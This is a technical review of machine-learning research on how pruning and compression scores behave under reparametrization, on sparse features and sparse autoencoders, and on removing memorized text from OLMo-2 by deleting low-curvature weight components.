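Rotating the hidden activations of a ReLU layer would normally change the function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. In many transformers, however, one can rotate the residual stream, the vector to which each block adds its output, without changing the function. Each block in these models first divides the vector by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't affect. After folding the normalization's learned scales into the next weights, one can rotate the whole stream and compensate in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream to align its coordinates with the principal components of its activations, then deletes the components with the least variance.

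Rotating the input coordinates can substantially change pruning scores. Suppose the output is again $x_1 - x_2$, and the inputs have mean square 1 and correlation 0.9. Up to a common factor, Wanda's squared scores for the two weights are both 1. If the inputs are rotated to $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$, their mean squares are 1.9 and 0.1, the weights become 0 and $\sqrt2$, and the scores become 0 and 0.2. The first rotated weight can then be deleted without changing the output, whereas deleting either original weight would change it.

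### Which scores survive

Rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change Wanda's ranking, because Wanda only compares weights within a row. Rescaling by a factor $c$ multiplies all the weights in the neuron's incoming row by $c$, so their scores also grow by a factor of $c$ and stay in the same order. In the next layer, it divides the weights on this neuron by $c$ and multiplies the neuron's activation norm by $c$, so their scores don't change.

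Comparing Wanda's scores across a whole layer would make the choice of weights to prune depend on each unit's scale, because scaling up a unit's incoming weights would raise the scores in its row relative to the other rows. This may be another reason why Sun and colleagues got better results comparing within rows. LLaMA models don't use ReLU, but their feed-forward blocks multiply two linear outputs together, and one of these can be rescaled in the same way. SparseGPT compares weights from different rows, so its choice of which to delete depends on the scale of each output.

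The table shows how three changes that leave the function unchanged affect the main scores. Here $SS^\top = A$ and $RR^\top = G$, as in low-rank compression.

| Score | Rescale an input | Rescale an output | Rotate the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a weight | changes | changes | changes |
| Fisher diagonal | changes | changes | changes |
| Squared weight times Fisher | same | same | changes |
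| Wanda | same | same order within rows | changes |
| Singular values of $W$ | changes | changes | same |
| Singular values of $WS$ | same | changes | same |
| Singular values of $R^\top W S$ | same | same | same |

The last row follows from how $A$ and $G$ transform. If a layer's inputs become $Bx$ and its outputs become $Cs$, for invertible matrices $B$ and $C$, then $W$ becomes $CWB^{-1}$, $S$ becomes $BS$, and $R$ becomes $C^{-\top}R$. Both $B$ and $C$ cancel in $R^\top W S$. Whitening with $A$ alone cancels only $B$, the change to the inputs.

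### Any metric can be invariant

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that invariance is not a reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. A metric uses a matrix $M$ to measure the length of a small change $d$ through $d^\top M d$. Ordinary distance between weights uses the identity matrix. Transforming $M$ by the same law as $F$ keeps lengths the same for any choice of $M$. People think ordinary distance depends on the parametrization because they leave the identity matrix out of their formulas and so forget to transform it.

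For example, the loss $\theta^2$ has curvature 2. If we switch to $\psi = 3\theta$, the loss becomes $\psi^2/9$, with curvature $2/9$. The metric also changes, from 1 to $1/9$, so the curvature divided by the metric is still 2.

Forgetting this step can change a model's score. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a trained network's approximate marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that uses the determinant of the Hessian. They then rewrote the same network with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of the weights separately, and repeated the calculation without the step. The log score fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the loss term was −143.4 both times.

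Their argument applies when someone rewrites a model and keeps track of the change. In the ReLU example, however, a trained network with weights $(10, 0.1)$ comes with no record of whether the identity matrix belongs to these weights or to $(1, 1)$, and the two choices rank the weights differently. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a reparametrization, which gives the same model a second set of coordinates, from the ReLU rescaling, which moves between two points in one set of coordinates. They call the rescaling a symmetry and leave its analysis to future work. For a symmetry, a score has to agree when it is computed afresh at each point from only the network and the data. The Fisher matrix meets this requirement, but weight size does not.

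The Fisher matrix is still not the only one that passes. Kristiadi and colleagues describe a whole family of matrices that standard differentiation software transforms correctly without extra work:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(J^\top M J),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's raw outputs with respect to its weights and $M$ depends only on those outputs and the labels. With $M$ equal to the identity, this measures the average squared change in the raw outputs. Other choices of $M$ give the Fisher matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher.

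Preferring the Fisher matrix therefore requires another reason, such as its link to KL divergence. Berman and colleagues also cite Čencov's theorem that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only one that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that keeps all the information about the parameters. Unlike the ReLU argument, this theorem is about how the data are represented, not the weights.

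### Does the empirical Fisher fail?

Ahmed and colleagues appear to contradict Kristiadi and colleagues about the empirical Fisher. They define a sharpness measure, $\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1}H)$, which is invariant at a minimum because $F$ and $H$ transform in the same way there. In practice they estimate it from diagonals as

$$\sum_i \frac{H_{ii}}{F_{ii} + \lambda},$$

where the small constant $\lambda$, called damping, prevents division by values near zero. When they rescaled a network's layers without changing its function, this measure was much more stable than the trace of the Hessian, but it did change. They blame the empirical Fisher, on the grounds that rescaling changes the size of the gradients and so changes the matrix when one estimates it again.

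That explanation can't be right, because the gradients change exactly according to the transformation law. For any given label, the gradient on each example transforms by $T^{-\top}$, so the average of the outer products obeys the same law as $F$, whether the labels come from the dataset or from the model. Despite the name, Ahmed and colleagues draw their labels from the model, so they estimate the diagonal of the true Fisher matrix. Drawing new labels after the rescaling adds some sampling noise but no systematic error, since the model's predictions haven't changed.

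Using only the diagonal can't explain the failure either. Rescaling layers multiplies each weight $i$ by its own factor $t_i$, so $H_{ii}$ and $F_{ii}$ both scale by $1/t_i^2$ and their ratio stays the same.

This leaves damping. In the two-weight network with a perfect fit, where $H = F$, the undamped sum is 2 both before and after the rescaling. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the sum is 1.98 for the weights $(1, 1)$. For $(10, 0.1)$ it is

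$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.01} + \frac{100}{100 + 0.01} \approx 1.50 .$$

The same rescaling increases the trace of the Hessian about fiftyfold. A damped measure is therefore much more stable than the trace, though it is not invariant. This matches what Ahmed and colleagues saw.

The paper's results on handwritten digits also suggest that damping had a large effect. At every checkpoint it lists, its measure is roughly 500 times the trace of the Hessian, although the trace ranges from 0.4 to 176. A ratio this steady requires the denominators to stay near 0.002 while the curvature changes by a factor of hundreds. A constant $\lambda$ would keep them there, whereas the Fisher values tend to shrink along with the curvature as the model becomes confident. However, the paper gives $\lambda$ as $10^{-6}$ for a related measurement, which is far too small to produce this ratio. Testing several values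 of $\lambda$ would settle whether damping explains it.

The two papers are compatible once we account for damping. Kristiadi and colleagues make their claim about the full, undamped matrix. They note that a diagonal approximation transforms correctly only when each weight changes separately, and that damping causes further failures. K-FAC is invariant to linear changes of a layer's inputs and outputs, but not to arbitrary changes of its weights, and it usually includes its own damping. Ahmed and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest K-FAC as a way to get exact invariance under any reparametrization.

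Damping is hard to avoid in a measure that needs $F^{-1}$, because the rescaling symmetry makes $F$ singular. Increasing $w_1$ by 1% and decreasing $w_2$ by 1% has no first-order effect on the predictions, so $d^\top F d = 0$, where $d$ is the direction of that change. Every hidden ReLU unit adds such a direction. Importance scores that multiply by $F$ instead of $F^{-1}$ don't have this problem.

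### Pruning by Fisher distance

Berman and colleagues derive their pruning score from the geometry. Setting a weight to zero moves the model a finite distance, and they measure that distance with the Fisher metric. If the other weights stay fixed, the length of the path for weight $k$ is

$$\int_0^{|w_k|} \sqrt{F_{kk}}\; dw ,$$

with $F_{kk}$ evaluated along the way. If $F_{kk}$ is constant, this equals $\sqrt{F_{kk}}\,|w_k|$, which ranks weights in the same order as $F_{kk} w_k^2$.

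The integral stays the same under some changes of coordinate that alter the simple product. Suppose $F_{kk} = 1$ everywhere and $w_k = 1$, and replace the weight with $u = w + w^3$. The weight becomes 2, but the Fisher value falls to $1/16$ because $du/dw = 4$, so the product $\sqrt{F}\,|u|$ falls from 1 to 0.5. The integral is still 1. Squared weight times Fisher is invariant to changes of scale, but not to every smooth change of a single coordinate.

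Berman and colleagues pruned two small image classifiers, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They removed 0 to 100% of the weights in steps of 10 percentage points, without retraining. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy relative to the unpruned model, averaged over five training runs. A score of 1 would mean that accuracy did not fall until every weight was removed.

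| Score | Connected, MNIST | Connected, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, MNIST | Transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.907 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.678 |
| Fisher diagonal | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.484 |
| $\sqrt{F_{kk}}\,\lvert w_k\rvert$, computed once | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| The same, recomputed at each step | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Fisher averaged along the path | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.791 |

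The difference was especially large for the transformer on CIFAR-10. With half the weights removed, pruning by the Fisher diagonal kept 29% of the original accuracy, while every version of the Fisher distance kept more than 94%. These results fit the two-weight example, but they don't show that invariance causes the improvement, because the product also estimates the damage from deleting a weight.

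Recomputing the Fisher values as pruning proceeds helps more than averaging them along the path. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the path average took 4.6 days to compute and recomputing at each step took 37 seconds, with the same result. Berman and colleagues leave open why the cruder formula works so well. The reason may partly be that a ReLU network's raw outputs are piecewise linear in any single weight. In the two-weight example, the Fisher value of $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, which doesn't change as $w_1$ moves to zero. This explanation is incomplete, because in a classifier the Fisher value also depends on the predicted probabilities, and a transformer's attention layers are not piecewise linear.

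All of these scores assume a diagonal Fisher matrix, but the rescaling symmetry shows that this can't be accurate for a ReLU network. If $d$ is the direction that enlarges a unit's incoming weights and shrinks its outgoing ones by the same percentage, then $d^\top F d = 0$. If $F$ were diagonal, $d^\top F d$ would be proportional to the sum of $F_{ii} w_i^2$ over all the unit's weights, so each of those weights would have a score of zero, however useful the unit was. The off-diagonal entries have to be large enough to cancel that sum.

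### Fisher values and size in the grokking study

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to give correct answers on new ones. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. One network, with 174,193 parameters, learned addition modulo 113, and another, with 6,798, learned to tell ordered from disordered states of a simple model of a magnet. Pruning by the Fisher diagonal worked less well than pruning by weight size. Manning-Coe and colleagues find this puzzling because they expected the Fisher diagonal to be a more refined measure of importance, and its values were spread much more unequally than the weights.

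One explanation is that differences in scale alone can produce a wide spread of Fisher values. In the two-weight example, the weights differ after the rescaling by a factor of 100 in size and 10,000 in Fisher value, although they are equally important. The Fisher diagonal also protects weights that are almost zero, which may have contributed.

Training may also make weight size a better guide to importance than the example suggests. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$, so it favours the balanced version. Manning-Coe and colleagues used weight decay in both tasks, and ranked weights by size within each layer to allow for differences in scale between layers. In their most compressible networks for modular addition, trained with stronger weight decay and small initial weights, removing the smallest 95% of the weights lowered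 accuracy by 5%.

### Invariant scores still depend on the data

The transformation law compares two versions of a network on the same inputs, so it places no limit on how much a score may change when the inputs change. Take a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x),$$

which computes the absolute value of $x$. If the calibration inputs are all positive with mean square 1, squared weight times Fisher is 1 for both weights of the first unit and 0 for both weights of the second. If the inputs are all negative, the scores are the other way round. Both sets of scores survive any rescaling of the units. Someone who prunes with only positive inputs would still delete the second unit at a predicted cost of zero, and the network would then output 0 for every negative number.

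## Sparse features in a plane and what their covariance hides

Two datasets can give a layer the same activation covariance $A$ even when the individual activations are structured very differently. This difference matters if a network stores many properties of its input in few dimensions and uses each property only rarely, as many interpretability researchers believe large language models do.

### Five features in two dimensions

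These researchers usually assume that a network represents each property of its input, such as being in French, as a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $c_i$ on the current input, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i = \Phi c,$$

where the $f_i$ are the columns of $\Phi$. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another. Superposition means storing more than $d$ features in directions that overlap.

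Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths and then restore it. Each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network computed $x = \Phi c$, with fewer dimensions than features, and then estimated the strengths as

$$\hat c = \mathrm{relu}(\Phi^\top x + b).$$

Training adjusted $\Phi$ and the bias $b$ to reduce the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenters had chosen.

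The network's solution for five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were active. When no feature was ever zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon depends on the ReLU. If the directions have length 1 and one feature has strength 1, the estimates for its two neighbours receive 0.31 each, and those for the other two receive −0.81 each. A bias of −0.31 cancels the positive values, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Making the directions slightly longer compensates for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's estimate. When several features are active together, their interference adds up and the bias no longer removes all of it,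 so the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are rarely active together.

Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. The squared error of a linear network depends on the features only through their means and second moments, so making the features sparser does not change the solution if those stay the same.

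Networks with a ReLU also store principal components when features are common or strongly correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features in two dimensions. The two features in a pair were always active together. When the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time, the network stored all six features in a hexagon. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapsed, meaning that the network stored the principal component $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ of its features $a$ and $b$ but did not store $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Two pairs collapsed at 15–20% and all three at 25–50%. Above 50%, the solution was close to ordinary PCA. Elhage and colleagues warn that some of this geometry may be specific to their toy model.

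### Directions that the covariance does not identify

Suppose the feature strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and mean square 1. Then

$$A = \mathbb{E}\,(\Phi c\, c^\top \Phi^\top) = \Phi\Phi^\top .$$

For any rotation matrix $Q$, replacing $\Phi$ with $\Phi Q$ leaves $A$ unchanged, because $QQ^\top = I$. So we cannot recover the feature directions even from a perfect estimate of $A$.

Suppose two independent features lie in a plane, and each is active on 1% of tokens, with strength 10 or −10 equally often. The mean square of each is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. If the features lie along the axes, the activation covariance $A$ is the identity matrix. Rotating both features by 45 degrees leaves $A$ unchanged, and every direction in the plane is an equally good principal component. Chen and Rohe (2021), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, similarly point out that in PCA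 generally, rotating the leading components among themselves does not change how much variance they explain together.

The average fourth power does differ between these cases. If the features lie along the axes, the average along each axis is $0.01 \times 10^4 = 100$. After the rotation, the coordinate along an axis is $(c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt2$, and the average is $(100 + 100 + 6)/4 = 51.5$. For a Gaussian with the same covariance, it is 3 in every direction.

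Fourth powers are not always enough either. Three such features at 120 degrees to one another, each active on 1% of tokens with strength 8.16 or −8.16, again make $A$ the identity. The average fourth power is 51.5 in every direction of the plane, but the average sixth power is about 3,350 along a feature's line and 2,875 halfway between two neighbouring lines. The fourth power doesn't vary because turning the plane by 60 degrees maps the three lines onto themselves, and a fourth-order average with that symmetry must be constant. If the strengths were always positive, the two ends of each line would differ and third powers would be enough.

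The choice of direction matters for compression, as it did in the example of French and computer code. If a layer passes the two-feature plane through unchanged and we have to reduce the layer to rank 1, removing any direction in the plane gives an average squared error of 1, so $A$ can't be used to choose between them. But removing the direction of one feature leaves the other intact, while removing a direction halfway between them merges the two.

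### Rare features get little weight

A feature that is active with probability $p$ at strength $s$ has a mean square of $ps^2$, so a rare, strong feature can get the same score as a constant, weak one. For example, a mean square of 0.01 can come from a constant strength of 0.1, or from a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000. If we delete a weight of 1 on the feature, the largest squared error on any token is 0.01 in the first case and 100 in the second.

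In the earlier low-rank example with weights 3 and 1, whitening dropped the weight of 3 because its activation had this same mean square of 0.01. If that activation is a rare spike of 10, the compressed layer's output is wrong by 30 whenever the spike occurs, even though the average squared error is only 0.09.

Fourth powers would give rare features far more weight. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has an average fourth power of 1, compared with 0.0001 for a feature with a constant strength of 0.1.

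### Rare features may be missing from the sample

SparseGPT's calibration text has 262,144 tokens. If a feature is active once per million tokens, independently each time, the probability that it never occurs in such a sample is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{262144} \approx e^{-0.262} \approx 0.77 .$$

Real features probably cluster, because a document that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again. If the feature occurs in bursts of ten tokens with the same overall frequency, the probability of missing it rises to about 0.97.

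When a sample doesn't contain the feature, the only remedy is more text, or text chosen to include it. Examining inputs one by one would not help, because none has the feature, and neither would higher moments, because the feature contributes zero to all of them. If occurrences are independent, about 3 million tokens give a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once. The 20 million tokens that Merullo and colleagues used would contain it about 20 times on average.

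### When the covariance is enough

If activations are Gaussian with mean zero, $A$ determines their whole distribution, including every higher moment, so there are no hidden feature directions to find. (If the mean is not zero, one needs the mean as well.) Sparse features are far from Gaussian, as the difference between 100 and 3 shows.

For other distributions, $A$ is still enough to compute the average squared error of a single linear layer, by the trace identity. But in both cases, the sample has to represent the inputs the model will receive later.

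### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the directions that $A$ leaves open. It assumes that the strengths $c_i$ are statistically independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. The method starts by whitening the data, which uses up the information in $A$ and leaves only a rotation to find. As Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, explain, no method based only on means and covariances can find the remaining directions. ICA therefore searches for a unit vector $w$ that makes the distribution of $w \cdot x$ as non-Gaussian as possible. One measure is the excess kurtosis, which for whitened data is

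$$\mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot x)^4 - 3 .$$

In the two-feature example, this is 97 along a feature and 48.5 halfway between the features, so the search ends at a feature. In practice, ICA often replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, so that a few extreme values do not dominate.

Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, describe when the data determine the feature directions, up to order and scale. If there are no more features than dimensions and the directions are linearly independent, this is possible exactly when at most one feature is Gaussian. It fails with two Gaussian features because mixing them in the right proportions gives two new independent Gaussians. If there are more features than dimensions and none is Gaussian, it is enough that no two directions lie on the same line.

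The fourth-order counterpart of $A$ shows where the extra information comes from. With independent features, it is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, f_i \otimes f_i \otimes f_i \otimes f_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathbb{E}\,c_i^4 - 3\,(\mathbb{E}\,c_i^2)^2,$$

if the strengths have mean zero. (Here $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next.) For Gaussian features, $\lambda_i$ is zero and the feature disappears from the sum. Many such sums can be split into their terms in only one way, whereas $\Phi\Phi^\top$ can be split in infinitely many. The three features at 120 degrees are an exception, and they need the sixth-order version.

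For 4,096 activations, a summary of this kind would have $4{,}096^4$ entries, about 280 trillion, although many are duplicates. ICA avoids storing it by going back to the inputs for each new $w$.

It also needs a lot of data. Ricci and colleagues studied inputs with one non-Gaussian direction hidden among $d$ dimensions of Gaussian noise. Efficient algorithms need at least on the order of $d^2$ samples to find it, and the popular algorithm FastICA needs on the order of $d^4$. With 4,096 dimensions, $d^2$ is about 17 million. Real data can be easier because they are often more strongly non-Gaussian. On patches of photographs, the number of samples FastICA needed to find a non-Gaussian direction grew only as $d^2$.

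### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

When there are more features than dimensions, knowing the directions is not enough to work out the strengths on a given input, because many combinations produce the same $x$. Sparse coding chooses a combination with few or small strengths. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, use the objective

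$$\min_{c \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\,\|x - \Phi c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i .$$

The procedure solves this problem for each input, then changes $\Phi$ slightly to reduce the average result, and repeats.

Penalising the sum of the strengths can identify directions that penalising their squares cannot. To reproduce the input $(10, 0)$ from the two-feature example, a dictionary with directions along the axes needs one strength of 10, while one with directions at 45 degrees needs two strengths of 7.07. The squares add up to 100 either way, but the sum rises from 10 to 14.1, so the penalty is lower for the true directions. The penalty also works for the three features at 120 degrees, where turning the dictionary by 30 degrees increases the sum by 15% for an input along one feature. Sparse coding therefore does not need to calculate fourth or sixth powers, because any average that is not quadratic can contain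 information missing from $A$.

Belsten and colleagues applied the method to simulated responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor to natural scenes. PCA gave one light–dark axis and two axes that compare receptor types. After whitening, the excess kurtosis was −0.6 along the light–dark axis and 4.3 and 27.0 along the other two. Sparse coding with six directions found red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The dataset had over 225 million pixels, and Belsten and colleagues say that tens of thousands would have been too few to capture the rare saturated colours.

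Solving an optimization problem for every token is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a simple encoder to estimate the strengths in one step:

$$z = \mathrm{relu}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b' .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned feature directions, and there are usually many times more of them than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimizes the average of $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values of $z$ on each input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that such a simple encoder may be unable to find the solutions that sparse coding would.

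### How well sparse autoencoders recover features

Researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct feature count and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

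Rare features again have low weight in SAE training. An SAE needs individual inputs to train, but it still measures reconstruction by squared error, so missing a rare feature adds little to its loss. SAEs can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch instead of per input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

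Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.72 on finding known concepts, while the restricted versions scored 0.87 and 0.69. One restricted version kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so up to 36% of its squared length could still lie outside the original direction. These results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, though they don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing.

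Squared error can also hide poor reconstruction when one direction has much more variance than the others. Massive activations, the extreme values that also distort pruning scores, can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this component. That outside variance was only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it left less than 0.04% of the total variance unexplained.

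The dominant component also makes the learned features less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting values and ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. Of the top 50, 6.4% had a match in another run. TopK limits only the number of active features, so several features whose other parts cancel can reconstruct the dominant direction as well as one feature aligned with it. A penalty on the sum of the features' strengths favours the single aligned feature, for the same reason as in the two-feature example. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

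Delisle and Tan got a similar improvement by removing the dominant component before training and adding it back afterwards. But only 44–68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred between runs, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked features much better than the instability of the other features.

SAEs also need more data to find stable features than to reconstruct activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched a reference feature. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the remaining mismatch may not be due to the amount of data, since SAEs trained on identical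 data also differ in their features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that even if two encoders agreed on the feature directions, they could still disagree on the strengths. For some sets of directions, both encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which both directions and strengths are nearly unique, including that the features in the data are distinct enough and that no two always occur together. If two features always appear in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and no statistic of the activations can separate them.

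One can also look for separate components in the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and train them so that only a few are needed for each input. On the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, this recovered one component per feature, up to a small error. The method selects the components for each input using gradients computed separately for that input. Braun and colleagues tested it only on toy models, and they list the amount of computation it requires among the obstacles to using it on larger ones.

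## Removing low-curvature weight components from OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues split the weights of a full language model, OLMo-2 7B, into components using only the K-FAC averages $A$ and $G$, without the separate gradient for each input that Braun and colleagues needed. They then deleted the components with the lowest average curvature. The edited model could no longer recite most of the training text it had memorized. It also got worse at arithmetic, but barely worse at most logic puzzles.

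### Ranking pairs of eigenvectors

Write the two matrices in terms of their eigenvectors:

$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad A = \sum_j \mu_j\, v_j v_j^\top .$$

The $v_j$ are the principal directions of the activations entering the layer, and the $u_i$ are those of the gradients at its output. Each set is a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors, so we can write the weight matrix exactly as

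$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j .$$

The SVD matches each input direction with one output direction. Here every input direction is combined with every output direction, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 17 million components instead of 4,096. The matrices $u_i v_j^\top$ are also the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix $G \otimes A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues call this product the curvature mass of the pair. Their edit has four steps:

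1. Compute $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens of training text.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices and the coefficients $C_{ij}$.
3. Go through the pairs from the largest $\lambda_i \mu_j$ to the smallest, and keep them until they account for 60% of the total curvature mass.
4. Set the coefficients of all other pairs to zero and rebuild the matrix.

They applied the edit to the gate and up projections, the two matrices that receive a feed-forward block's input, in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32.

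For example, suppose the values of $\lambda$ are 3 and 1, and the values of $\mu$ are 4 and 1. Their pairwise products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first pair alone reaches 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three pairs.

This ranking ignores how large the coefficients are. Putting $D = -C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$ into the K-FAC expression $\operatorname{tr}(GDAD^\top)$ gives

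$$C_{ij}^2\, \lambda_i \mu_j ,$$

and the costs of several pairs simply add up, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. If the top pair in the example has a coefficient of 0.1 and the pair with product 3 has a coefficient of 2, their costs are 0.12 and 12. The edit keeps the first and deletes the second. It is the equivalent of pruning by the Fisher diagonal without the squared weight. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the edit on the smaller OLMo-2 1B, proposes including $C_{ij}^2$ in the ranking, but it lists only the original paper's figures as expected results. Including the coefficient should do less damage overall, but it could also protect memorized text stored with large coefficients.

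### Why memorized passages can look flat

The edit builds on research on single training examples. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy propose the curvature of the loss around a training example as a measure of how much a network has memorized it. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging curvature over many passages reverses this relationship, because the sharp directions differ from passage to passage.

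Suppose each of 10,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, and all of them have a curvature of 1 along one shared direction. If the directions are perpendicular, the average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$ along each of the others. Averaging spreads the same total curvature over many more directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual directions largely cancel in the average, but contributions to the Fisher matrix are squares, so they can't cancel.

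Memorized passages might also have low curvature in these averages because of the sample's size. Twenty million tokens are a small part of the model's training text, so most memorized passages are probably missing from the sample and contribute nothing.

The other reason is that a model reciting a passage assigns each next token a probability close to 1. A prediction with probability $p$ contributes to the Fisher matrix roughly in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.5$. The Fisher matrix for a perfectly memorized passage might therefore be small, even if a large change to the weights would ruin the recitation. Garg and colleagues don't rule this out, because they average curvature over all of training, including the time before the network has fitted the example. Merullo and colleagues also note that Garg and colleagues measure curvature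 with respect to the inputs instead of the weights.

All three explanations predict that deleting low-curvature components will reduce recitation, so the success of the edit doesn't tell us which is right.

### Recitation before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training text where the 7B model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. They used half of these to choose the settings and the other half for testing. They also tested whether the model could complete the last eight tokens of 512 famous quotations, which they did not use to choose settings. The table gives the percentage of exact completions and the perplexity on other text.

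| Edit | 7B, training text | 7B, quotations | 7B, perplexity | 1B, training text | 1B, quotations | 1B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping the loss on other text low. It works well on passages like those on its list but leaves most of the quotations intact, whereas the K-FAC edit suppresses both.

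Exact recall is easy to disrupt, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got 93% of tokens right would complete only about 3% of the passages. But the edited model usually got more than a few tokens wrong. Only 8.8% of its completions of training text were at least three-quarters correct, measured by the number of token changes needed to fix them. General damage to the model also probably doesn't explain the drop, since BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than this edit did and still left 60% of the quotations intact.

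The edit doesn't erase the memorized text completely. When Merullo and colleagues shifted where the prompt began, the average length of text they could extract exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have fully removed memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Is curvature needed?

Plain SVD does about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model, although it uses no data statistics. On the 500 test passages, the difference between 3.4% and 3.0% is two passages. On the quotations, K-FAC leaves about 82 and SVD about 90, a difference well within sampling error. The SVD edit also changed only layer 21. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular directions of $W$ may happen to line up with the main directions of the activations, but did not test this directly.

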